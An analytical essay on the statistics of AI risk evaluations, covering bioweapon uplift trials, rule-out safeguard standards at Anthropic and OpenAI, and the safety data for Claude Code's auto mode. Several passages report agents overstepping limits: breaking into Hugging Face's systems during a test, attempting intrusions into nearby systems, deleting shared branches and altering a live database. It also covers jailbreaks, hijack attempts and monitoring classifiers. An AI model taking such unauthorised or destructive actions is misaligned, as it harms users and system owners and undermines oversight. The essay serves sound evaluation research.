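In a study of a new medicine's benefits, correcting for multiple comparisons protects patients, because a false positive means selling them a useless drug. In an ordinary test for harm, a positive result is a warning, so the same correction makes real harm easier to miss. Spotify's launch rule avoids this problem for guardrail metrics with a non-inferiority margin, because a change has to pass every one of them.

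How much statistical power the correction removes depends on how the harm is distributed. If a model gives substantial help on all ten outcomes, at least one will probably be significant even at the stricter threshold. The loss of power is greatest when the help is concentrated in one outcome or spread thinly over many. Suppose the true effect on each of ten independent outcomes is only one standard error. After the correction, the chance that any of them is significant is about 30%. A single test of their average has an 89% chance of being significant, because random errors partly cancel out. The real advantage of averaging is smaller, because scores from the same people tend to rise and fall together.

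### The dispute over OpenAI's analysis

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that OpenAI had used the wrong test. A correction for multiple comparisons makes sense when researchers search through many possible effects without expecting any particular one. Marcus thought OpenAI had asked a single obvious question, whether GPT-4 made people more accurate, and should have answered it with one test of total accuracy. By OpenAI's own account, the result of that test would have been significant. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, also says that critics objected mainly to the correction.

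Marcus had other evidence that the help was real. When he counted only high-scoring answers, the biologists with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks. He compared this to getting five tails in five coin tosses, a 1 in 32 chance. That comparison overstates the evidence, because the same people did all five tasks. If the GPT-4 group happened to contain a few better biologists, it could have done better on every task for that reason alone.

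On one task, 4 of the 25 biologists with GPT-4 got a high score, compared with 1 of the 25 without it. Marcus described this as a fourfold increase in the chance of success. The difference could easily be luck, since an exact one-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.17. But if the true rates were 16% and 4%, a study with 25 people in each group would fail to find a statistically significant difference more than half the time, even without correction for multiple comparisons.

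OpenAI had good reason to correct for multiple comparisons. Without a correction, researchers can test dozens of outcomes and report whichever one supports their view. The company's critics could have done the same by picking total accuracy after seeing that it was significant. Marcus's argument is strongest if total accuracy was the obvious main outcome from the start, which is plausible but easier to claim once the results are known. Researchers usually prevent this dispute by registering one main outcome before collecting data.

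OpenAI also wrote that the sample was big enough to detect only very large effects, and that GPT-4 might well help experts even though no result was significant. It warned that for tests of this kind "false negatives are potentially much more costly than false positives". Marcus's complaint that nobody can prove a null hypothesis therefore applies more to people who reported the study as reassuring than to OpenAI's own discussion. The complaint is also only partly right, because a large enough study can show that any help is small, even though it can't prove that there is none.

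OpenAI could have used a looser threshold and checked any alarm with a second study before acting on it. Marcus suggested a larger follow-up study of experts with a single preregistered test. Suppose a company tests ten independent outcomes at the 5% level, then retests only those that raise an alarm, using new participants and the same threshold. A harmless model has about a 2.5% chance of raising an alarm in both rounds. If the first round has 80% power to detect an effect on one outcome and the second has 95%, the company will detect the effect 76% of the time, compared with 50% for a single round corrected for testing ten outcomes. A false alarm in the first round means running a second study, but that is worthwhile if missing a real effect could help someone cause an epidemic.

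### Meta's release of Llama 3

Meta used a non-significant result to support its release of Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) describes an experiment in which teams of two spent six hours planning a fictional biological or chemical attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had Llama 3 with tools for searching the web, finding scientific papers and running code. Experts scored the plans, and Meta combined the scores for each team.

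Meta found "no significant uplift", either overall or when it analysed the two model sizes and the two kinds of weapon separately. After discussing the results with specialists, it judged there was a "low risk" that releasing the models would increase the danger of such attacks. Meta's account does not include effect sizes, confidence intervals or the number of teams. It mentions a power analysis that found the sample sufficient, but not what size of uplift it was sufficient to detect.

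The strength of this evidence depends on the missing number of teams. With 64 teams in each condition, Meta's study would have had 80% power to detect an improvement of half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. With 30 in each, it would have had only 49%. The separate analyses add little reassurance because each used only part of the data, which made it more likely to miss an effect.

A second experiment tested help with cyberattacks. Meta asked 62 of its own staff, half of them experienced in offensive security, to attempt one simulated attack without the model and then a different one with it. It reported "insignificant uplift" for both experts and novices. Because everyone used the model second, practice would have made it look more helpful, and a harder second challenge would have hidden its help. "Insignificant" could mean that the difference was small or that it was not statistically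 significant, the same ambiguity that turned a weak crash study in Virginia into a finding of "no significant hazard".

The release needed unusually strong evidence because Meta published the models' weights, the numbers needed to run or modify them. A company that offers a model only through its own website can add safeguards later or withdraw it, but Meta could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. It also could not release the weights in stages and stop if problems appeared. Others could retrain the models or build better tools around them, so a six-hour session in 2024 may have underestimated what Llama 3 would eventually allow people to do.

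Meta's decision may still have been right. Models in 2024 were far weaker than today's, and the specialists Meta consulted may have had good reasons to consider the risk low. But readers of the paper can't tell how much of that judgement came from the experiment.

### The Active Site laboratory trial

Both of these studies tested what people could write down, which is only part of what an attacker would need. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site tested practical skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on harmless stand-ins for the steps of a more dangerous procedure. The group randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.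 The other 76 had only the internet.

The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks. The table gives the ratio of success rates, so a ratio above 1 means the models helped. The interval in the second row is a rough calculation from the counts.

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
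| Easiest core task | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.60 |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The difference in the main outcome was not significant (p = 0.76), and slightly fewer people succeeded with AI than without it. But only nine people succeeded in total. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed, which would have given the trial 90% power. Using the internet group's actual success rate, they calculated that the trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds. This calculation is legitimate, unlike "observed power", because it uses a hypothetical effect rather than the one the trial found.

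The estimate in the last row comes from a Bayesian model that Hong and colleagues added after seeing how few people had finished. The model combines all five tasks and allows for differences in difficulty and personal skill. Unlike a confidence interval, its 95% interval means that, given the model and its priors, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62. The probability that AI helps at all with a typical task is 85.5%. People with AI also tended to get further through each task, even when they didn't finish. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, describes the results as a positive trend that was not statistically significant.

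If the Bayesian estimate roughly follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 13% chance that the models at least doubled success on a typical task. Under the B/(B + L) rule, a company that considers a doubling unacceptable should release such models without safeguards only if releasing ones that had this effect would be less than about seven times as bad as withholding harmless ones. Someone who read only "no significant difference" would have no reason to compare those two harms.

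Hong and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons across tasks, arguing that a correction would be too strict because each task measured a different skill. On the easiest core task, the p-value was 0.059 for all participants and 0.025 for those who attended nearly every session. The second result is significant at the 5% level, but would not be if they had divided the threshold by the four tasks they tested.

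Registering one main outcome for the trial prevented the researchers from choosing a favourable result afterwards, but it also committed them to an outcome that turned out to be so difficult that it provided very little information.

### What the trial ruled out

The trial could not rule out a doubling, but it did rule out the 15-percentage-point increase that experts and experienced forecasters had predicted, from a 12% success rate without AI to 27% with it. The 95% interval for the main outcome runs from about 10 points lower with AI to 7 points higher.

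Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, makes this case in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. He considers the result very informative because it surprised most of the experts and led several to lower their estimates of the risk. It also gave them a baseline for what novices can do without AI, a point they had disagreed about. A non-significant result can be valuable if its interval excludes something people believed.

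Most flaws in an uplift study make a model look less helpful than it is. In OpenAI's study, the model refused at least once in about 10% of the students' conversations, and in Active Site's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. A determined attacker might get around refusals or spend months learning to use the model well. Such problems push the result towards no difference, as patients stopping their treatment did in the diabetes trials, and no difference is the favourable result in an inferiority test.

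The models' mistakes also held people back. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. On one core task, the original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as completing a planning step that required no laboratory skill, but they found that only 29 had a plan that could have worked. Twelve people completed the task, so the success rate among those with a workable plan may have been as high as 41%, compared with 21% on the original count. They also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, and they expect future trials to find more uplift.

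### Later studies that did find uplift

The same generation of models helped novices much more with work on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had no AI on three of the four sets where the researchers could compare them.

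This study had barely a third as many participants as Active Site's, but the effect was so large that even the lower end of the interval is well above a doubling. Its design was weaker because ten participants alternated between having AI and not having it instead of being randomly assigned, but that is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two results, suggests that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work. It also cites later evidence that current models can guide a user accurately through a complete laboratory procedure of the kind that worries biosecurity specialists. A company running tests in 2025 could have reported either no significant uplift or a great deal of it, depending on whether it tested only laboratory skills or only computer work.

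Amazon ran a larger study before releasing one of its models. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, recruited 527 non-experts to write plans for fictional attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some used the model from the start. Others wrote a plan without it, and some of them later used the model to revise their plans.

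Gupta and colleagues fixed their definition of "material uplift" in advance. The model had to raise scores on some measure by at least 10% of the scale, and the increase had to be significant after a Bonferroni correction. Both conditions had to hold for new plans and for revised ones. Stating a minimum size improves on the earlier studies because it forces a company to decide how much help is too much. But each extra condition makes a finding of material uplift less likely. If the corrected test has 50% power in each comparison and the two are independent, both will be significant only 25% of the time.

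More data would not fully solve this problem. If the model's true effect is exactly 10% of the scale, the estimate will fall below 10% in about half of comparisons, however many people take part. Amazon's rule therefore places a heavy burden of proof on whoever suspects harm. A non-inferiority test with the same margin would instead require the company to show that the uplift was smaller than 10% of the scale.

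Even so, the model met the definition for radiological weapons. Amazon trained it further to resist such requests, updated its content filters and tested it again before the wider release. Gupta and colleagues report that it no longer exceeded the threshold. That result is less reassuring if the second test was small, because a smaller test is easier to pass under this rule.

### How large a reassuring study would have to be

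A non-inferiority test needs a margin, and there is no agreed margin for uplift. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports one attempt to connect a trial's result to real harm. Forecasters predicted that if a repeat of Active Site's trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of an outbreak caused by humans would double. Active Site's intervals end at 2.62, so the trial rules out a fivefold uplift for the models of mid-2025. But few governments would accept a doubled chance of such an outbreak, so a sensible margin would have to be well below five.

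A tighter margin would require a much bigger trial. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI and the models make no difference, the researchers would need about 1,240 participants, eight times as many as Active Site had, for a 90% chance of ruling out a doubling of the success rate. Righetti puts the cost of the original trial at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 a person. At that rate, the larger trial would cost around $15 million, although some costs would not rise with the number of participants.

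Researchers need far fewer participants if they measure a task that more people can complete. To rule out a 50% relative increase in the success rate, they would need about 3,600 participants if 6.6% of the control group succeed, but about 210 if 55% do, as on the easiest core task. However, results on an easier task are weaker evidence of whether someone could complete the whole procedure.

A trial's result also goes out of date quickly. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running, and companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Righetti proposes large trials about twice a year, with quicker tests of each model in between. He accepts that this means some extra risk until the next trial, which may be tolerable if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release. A company can't do that for a model with open weights,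 so the evidence has to come before release.

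## Launching AI models when serious harm cannot be ruled out

AI companies often have to decide how to treat a new model before anyone has had time to measure how dangerous it is. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Two months later OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for the user. Neither company had shown that its model was dangerous enough to need the extra safeguards.

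### Rule-in and rule-out standards

Both companies' policies set capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before it needs stronger safeguards. Under a rule-in standard, a company adds the safeguards only if the evidence shows that the model has reached the threshold. Under a rule-out standard, it adds them unless the evidence shows that the model is below the threshold.

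A rule-in standard requires stricter safeguards only when there is strong evidence that a model could cause serious harm, so it works like an inferiority test. A company with weak evidence, or none because it did no testing, can keep its ordinary safeguards. Under a rule-out standard, which works like a non-inferiority test, the same company would have to add all the stricter safeguards.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of commitments on dangerous capabilities, already included a rule-out standard. In its announcement of the new safeguards, Anthropic explains that the policy requires a higher level of protection for models that reach a capability threshold and for models it has not yet found to be "sufficiently far below" one.

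### Claude Opus 4

A model reaches the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, make or use such weapons. It then needs the safeguards of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic had released all its earlier models under ASL-2, which relies largely on training a model to refuse dangerous requests.

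Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that the company "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard" for Claude Opus 4. The model had done clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on test tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some outside experts who tested it for dangerous abilities said that it performed "qualitatively differently from any model they previously tested".

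In one of the tests, an uplift trial, people spent up to two days writing a plan to acquire a biological weapon. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes groups of only 8 to 10 people. One group had the internet, another also had Claude with its safeguards removed, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. According to *Claude 4*, a technical primer that summarises Anthropic's results, the plans scored 25% without the model and 63% with Opus 4, or 2.53 times as high. Anthropic had set 2.8 times as the limit of acceptable risk.

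Under a rule-in standard, a ratio of 2.53 would have passed. Anthropic instead judged it too close to the limit of 2.8 to rule out the need for ASL-3. The margin of ±13 points on both scores supports that judgement, because the limit falls within the ratio's plausible range under either reading of the margin. If ±13 is the standard deviation among about nine people per group, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.8 to 3.6. If it is already a 95% interval for each score, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.4 to 4.4.

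Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day under the old ASL-2 safeguards. Its ratio was 1.70. If its scores varied as much as those of Opus 4, the upper bound would be about 2.5 on the first reading of "±13" and 3.1 on the second, so it is unclear whether this trial alone ruled out a ratio of 2.8. Anthropic also had results from other tests, and reported that Sonnet 4 was not near the level of concern.

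The experts' opinions were mixed. The Stack quotes Anthropic's finding that the experts saw "substantially increased risk" from Opus 4 in parts of the process of acquiring a weapon. But both models made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers from succeeding. A company that required proof of danger before strengthening its safeguards could have cited those errors as a reason not to.

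The tests may have mattered less to the decision than Anthropic's wording suggests. After launching Sonnet 3.7, the company had decided to apply the stricter protections to its next frontier model even if it had not established that they were necessary, because it wanted to have them ready and to practise using them. The case is therefore weak evidence of how Anthropic would act if test results unexpectedly required safeguards it had not planned to build.

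The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of dangerous material. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic designed them to make it hard to find a universal jailbreak, a way of wording requests that reliably gets round a model's defences. It also paid outsiders to look for such jailbreaks, and used more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights. It reserved the right to remove the ASL-3 protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

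### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats the model as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, while acknowledging that the company had no "definitive evidence" for this. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which defines the company's thresholds, sets High as the point where a model gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did.

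OpenAI's test results did not clearly place the model on either side of the threshold:

| Test | ChatGPT agent's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments (350 questions) | No better than earlier models | Above the human average of 40% |
| Correcting laboratory protocols (108 questions) | Best of the models tested | Below the median expert's 42% |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | Between 63% and 80% | Above most individual experts, but no better than their consensus |
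| Very hard questions that need a literature search (10 questions) | 4 correct | 1.5 correct for o3, an earlier model |

The last result comes from SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group. OpenAI describes the new model's result as significantly better than o3's, but the evidence is weak. A model with o3's 15% success rate would get at least four out of ten questions right about 5% of the time. SecureBio had also picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which made the new model look better by comparison.

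Seven biosecurity experts also spent three to five hours each with a version of the model that did not refuse dangerous requests. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. Novices would still need practical skills, and some of the model's mistakes could have set even semi-experienced people back by months.

OpenAI's main argument was that small gains add up. Its previous models were already close to the threshold, and several improvements that each looked minor could together take a model across it. A company that compares each model only with the last one can miss this, just as a company can miss a long series of small increases in its crash rate. Measuring each model against the tools of 2021 avoids the problem because that baseline does not improve with each release.

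OpenAI also acknowledged weaknesses in its tests that could make a model look safer than it is. It treats the scores as a lower bound on what a model can do, because attackers may find better ways to use the model than its testers did. Its confidence intervals may be too narrow, because they cover the variation between attempts at the same question but not all of the variation between questions. During some of SecureBio's tests, the agent stopped searching and working through problems and gave quick answers, which lowered its scores. Under a rule-in standard, each of these weaknesses would make it easier to launch without safeguards.

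The safeguards included training the model to refuse dangerous requests and using monitoring systems to flag suspicious ones for expert review. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, said the company could not be sure the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but that releasing it without such measures would have been "deeply irresponsible" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

### Why the launches went ahead

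In both launches, the company had not ruled out danger, so it changed which safeguards it used and released the model anyway. A rule-out standard of this kind is very different from a ban, because safeguards usually cost much less than giving up the product.

The table shows invented losses for each combination of true danger and decision. Suppose that withholding the model causes a loss of 100, because people would go without all its ordinary uses, and that the stricter safeguards prevent 90% of the harm.

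| | Launch with ordinary safeguards | Launch with stricter safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| The model is below the threshold | 0 | 2 (blocked requests from legitimate users, plus computing and staff costs) |
| The model is above the threshold | 1,000 (attackers get serious help) | 102 (the same 2, plus the 10% of the harm that gets through) |

If p is the probability that the model is above the threshold, the expected loss is 1,000p with ordinary safeguards and 2 + 100p with stricter ones. The stricter safeguards are better when p is above about 0.2%. Withholding the model, which has a loss of 100, is better than using the stricter safeguards only when p is above 98%. Without the stricter safeguards as an option, the company should withhold the model when p is above 10%.

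A slight suspicion therefore justifies safeguards but not a ban. This conclusion depends heavily on how well the safeguards work. If they prevent only half of the harm, the company should withhold the model when p is above about 20%. A company that justifies a launch by its safeguards therefore needs evidence that they work.

The companies' policies do allow for stopping. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may not release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A higher threshold, Critical, covers models that could create entirely new kinds of threat. OpenAI must halt further development of those models until it has specified good enough safeguards.

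Unlike Meta with Llama 3, both companies also ran their models on their own systems, so they could still change the safeguards after launch.

### The missing error rate

The FDA's rule for diabetes drugs set a margin of 1.3 and gave a drug exactly that harmful a 2.5% chance of passing. Neither AI company published a comparable error rate for ruling out a dangerous capability. Anthropic set a margin of 2.8 for one trial, but did not say how sure it had to be that the true ratio was lower, or how it would combine the trial with a dozen other tests and opinions.

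OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, but the final decision is a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI aims for tests with few false alarms and few misses, though its framework gives no figures for either.

Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, question how Anthropic got from its tests to the conclusion that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Drawing such conclusions is difficult partly because nobody knows how much a higher score on a virology quiz increases the chance of an attack. A precise error rate for the quiz could therefore make the danger seem better measured than it is. Even so, a company could state before testing which results would persuade it that a model was safe enough for ordinary safeguards. Otherwise, outsiders cannot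 tell whether its standard for ruling out risk is strict or lenient.

### OpenAI's standard from 2025 to 2026

The April 2025 Preparedness Framework was closer to a rule-in standard than OpenAI's July decision on ChatGPT agent. Under the framework, if a model's scores stayed below the indicative thresholds, OpenAI's safety advisers could conclude that it was not High and recommend nothing further. The July decision was therefore more cautious than the policy required. OpenAI used almost the same wording for GPT-5 in August. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, it says it is planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity as well.

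OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework says the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence. It gives this as an example of an "appropriate" safety margin but does not say how large a margin should be. The passage also describes OpenAI's past practice, which is weaker than a promise to do the same every time.

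In August OpenAI applied the same reasoning to Astra, a model still in development. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements and continued the rest. Whether this satisfied the instruction to "halt further development" depends on whether the new requirements counted as adequate safeguards for a Critical model, which the announcement does not discuss.

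Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a broader slowdown. OpenAI's agents had recently broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold until smaller runs produced more evidence that the models behaved as intended. The company now required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

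In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company concluded on 1 September that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. Under a rule-in standard, it could have kept developing the model for another 25 days without the new controls. The case illustrates the purpose of a rule-out standard, although one correct suspicion does not show how often such suspicions are right.

OpenAI planned to release Astra anyway, because it believed its safeguards had reduced the risk enough. Some of its evidence was that harmful behaviour did not appear in tests. In tests that tempted a model to break into nearby systems instead of doing its assigned task, an earlier model tried to break in 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI's announcement does not give the number of tests. Zero attempts in 50 tests would be consistent with a true rate of up to nearly 6%, and zero in 1,000 with a rate of up to 0.3%.

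By late September, OpenAI also wanted to change the default for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a detailed, evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI called that an aspiration and was still writing the framework. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described different measures for each stage: isolated computing environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse for public releases.

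OpenAI's standard at the end of 2026 is stricter than it was in early 2025. The company has acted on suspicion in both biology and cybersecurity, and it wants positive evidence of safety before training continues. It still has not said how strong that evidence must be.

### Anthropic's move away from thresholds

In February 2026, Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which puts less weight on determining whether a model has crossed capability thresholds and more on assessing overall risk. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had probably crossed the threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic still concluded that the risk of catastrophe was low. This conclusion required judgement because the model scored so close to the maximum on many tests that they could no longer measure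 how capable it was.

When a model gets nearly everything on a test right, interpreting the same test more strictly can't rule out that the model is dangerous, so some change in approach was probably unavoidable. The new approach can also consider how well the safeguards work and how people actually use the model.

Anthropic has since revised the policy four more times. The current version, 3.4, took effect in July 2026, according to the company's policy page (Anthropic, 2026), last updated on 2 December. The company now publishes regular reports that argue step by step for a conclusion about risk. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) claims that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four narrower claims, and in two of them it rates such misalignment as only "somewhat unlikely".

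Anthropic thus requires a persuasive overall argument that the risk is low, which is more than a rule-in standard would require. But the conclusions are stated in words that readers may interpret differently. If launching a harmful product is 50 times as bad as holding back a safe one, the launch is acceptable only when the probability of harm is below about 2%. Someone who takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% would therefore accept the risk, while someone who takes it to mean 5% would not.

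SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that, after several security incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models might tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions. The rating went from "very low" to "low", so outsiders can see that the estimate rose, but not by how much.

### The burden on legitimate users

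Precautions can block legitimate use even when the model is harmless. Suppose that one conversation in a million is part of a serious attempt to make a biological weapon, and that a classifier catches 95% of these while wrongly blocking 1 in 1,000 of all other conversations. It would block about 1,050 legitimate conversations for every dangerous one. Many of those would probably come from biologists, doctors and students, whose questions look most like an attacker's.

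Anthropic expects its classifiers to block some legitimate requests. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would at first cause more "friction" than it wanted, and could interrupt people defending their own systems against attack. OpenAI also estimated that monitoring its models in training and testing used about 20% as much computing power as running them.

One reply is that developers can reduce these drawbacks without giving up the precaution. Anthropic exempts some vetted organisations from its classifiers, and OpenAI gives selected security specialists access to more of Astra's abilities. Such schemes work best for established institutions, because an independent researcher or a student may have an equally good reason for asking but no practical way to prove it.

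A deeper objection is that no company can meet a standard that requires it to rule out serious harm. If every test result is only a lower bound on what a model can do, a company can always imagine an attacker who gets more out of the model than the tests did. The standard would then require safeguards for every model, and testing would be pointless.

Models have passed rule-out standards in practice. Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-3 for Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, and for the stricter ASL-4 for Opus 4. A rule-out standard requires only enough evidence that a model falls short of a stated level, not proof that it is harmless. The objection is stronger for today's best models, which are close to the thresholds or past them. Their safeguards have become more or less permanent, but mainly because the models are more capable.

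The objection would also be stronger if failing to rule out danger led to a ban. A company can reasonably act on much weaker evidence when the consequence is a classifier that occasionally blocks a harmless question.

### The developer as judge

At both companies, the people who decide whether a danger has been ruled out work for the company that wants to launch the model. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of OpenAI leaders. It makes a recommendation, which senior management can reject, and a board committee oversees the decision.

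Critics have found the resulting commitments hard to check. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says that the sections on safeguards "generally don't say anything about level of assurance". *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of that product's launch, says any claim to have met OpenAI's High security standard is "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

A company can also change the standard it has to meet. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that Anthropic had not publicly done so when it released Opus 4 under ASL-3, even though it said the model did not need ASL-4. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. This answers the charge that Anthropic broke its current policy, but it also confirms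 that the company can change the policy before a commitment falls due.

OpenAI's framework also allows the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it and remain more protective than the competitor. OpenAI decides whether the change meets the risk condition.

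The companies' best reply is that they do not rely only on their own staff. Deloitte graded Anthropic's trial, SecureBio tested ChatGPT agent, and both companies published results unfavorable to their models. NTI's *Risky Business*, from a group that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence. But outside testers usually supply evidence without any say in what the company does next. Anthropic also had Claude review part of the risk assessment for its August 2026 report, but that does not replace independent review.

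A rule-out standard can also improve a company's incentives. Under a rule-in standard, a developer that runs small or careless tests is less likely to find harm, and so can avoid adding safeguards. Under a rule-out standard, poor tests should fail to rule out serious harm, so the safeguards stay in place and the developer has a reason to test properly. This works only if the developer can't declare a weak result good enough, so a published margin and error rate would make the standard much more useful.

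Outsiders also need to know whether the safeguards are running. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers had been switched off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, and that the company downgraded its February verdict as a result. Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, so the danger may have been slight. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the gap, but it had relied on these safeguards in deciding to launch its models, and the public learned of the failure only because the company chose to report it.

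## Letting Claude Code act without asking first, 2026

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for its programming agent, Claude Code, on several subscription plans, as Hall (2026) reported in *PSA*. Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. It used to stop before most of these actions so the user could approve or reject them. In auto mode, an automated check reviews the actions in the user's place. When the check blocks something, Claude usually finds a safer way to do the job or asks the user.

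The agent needs some kind of review because it occasionally tries something dangerous. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, one of its 2026 models, sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes agents that deleted branches of shared code after misreading an instruction and tried to alter a database that a live service depends on.

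Anthropic offered some customers a preview of auto mode in March, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), then opened it to everyone in July and later made it the default. Auto mode replaced people's own review of the agent's actions with another safeguard, so whether it made them safer depends on how well they had been reviewing those actions.

### A non-inferiority claim with no margin

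In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic describes several months of research into whether the new default would be "as safe or safer than an average user clicking through prompts". The company concludes that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure tested.

This is a non-inferiority claim, and testing one requires a margin, such as the FDA's 1.3 for heart risk. Anthropic did not state a margin or specify whether it meant harm per action or per user. Even if the check let through a smaller share of dangerous actions than people do, users could suffer more harm if their agents attempted many more of them.

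| Evidence | Automated check | People | Support for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,053 planted commands | Blocked 89% | Blocked 13.6% | Strong, for obvious dangers |
| Flagged real sessions | Serious unrequested harm in 2.4% | Serious unrequested harm in 6.3% | Weak, because of how sessions were selected |
| 52 real actions that went too far | Missed 17% | Not measured | None without a human figure |
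| 720 attempts to hijack the agent | None succeeded | Not measured | Very little, though a good sign for Claude Code as a whole |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research | Missed 7% | Not measured | None without a human figure |

### The planted commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

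The testers blocked 143 of the commands and approved 910. The check blocked 937 of the same commands and let 116 through.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The check's block rate was 75 percentage points higher than the testers' (95% confidence interval 73 to 78), and it let through only 13% as many dangerous commands as they did (interval 11% to 15%). It would therefore have passed with any sensible margin, and even under a rule that required it to let through 80% fewer dangerous commands than the testers. Anthropic found a very large difference in favour of the new product, whereas Virginia's researchers had only failed to find an increase in crashes.

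Keeping the permission prompts alongside the check would have made little difference in this study. Together they would have blocked 943 commands, only 6 more than the check alone. The testers blocked about 15% of the commands that the check caught but 5% of those it missed, so the same commands tended to get past both.

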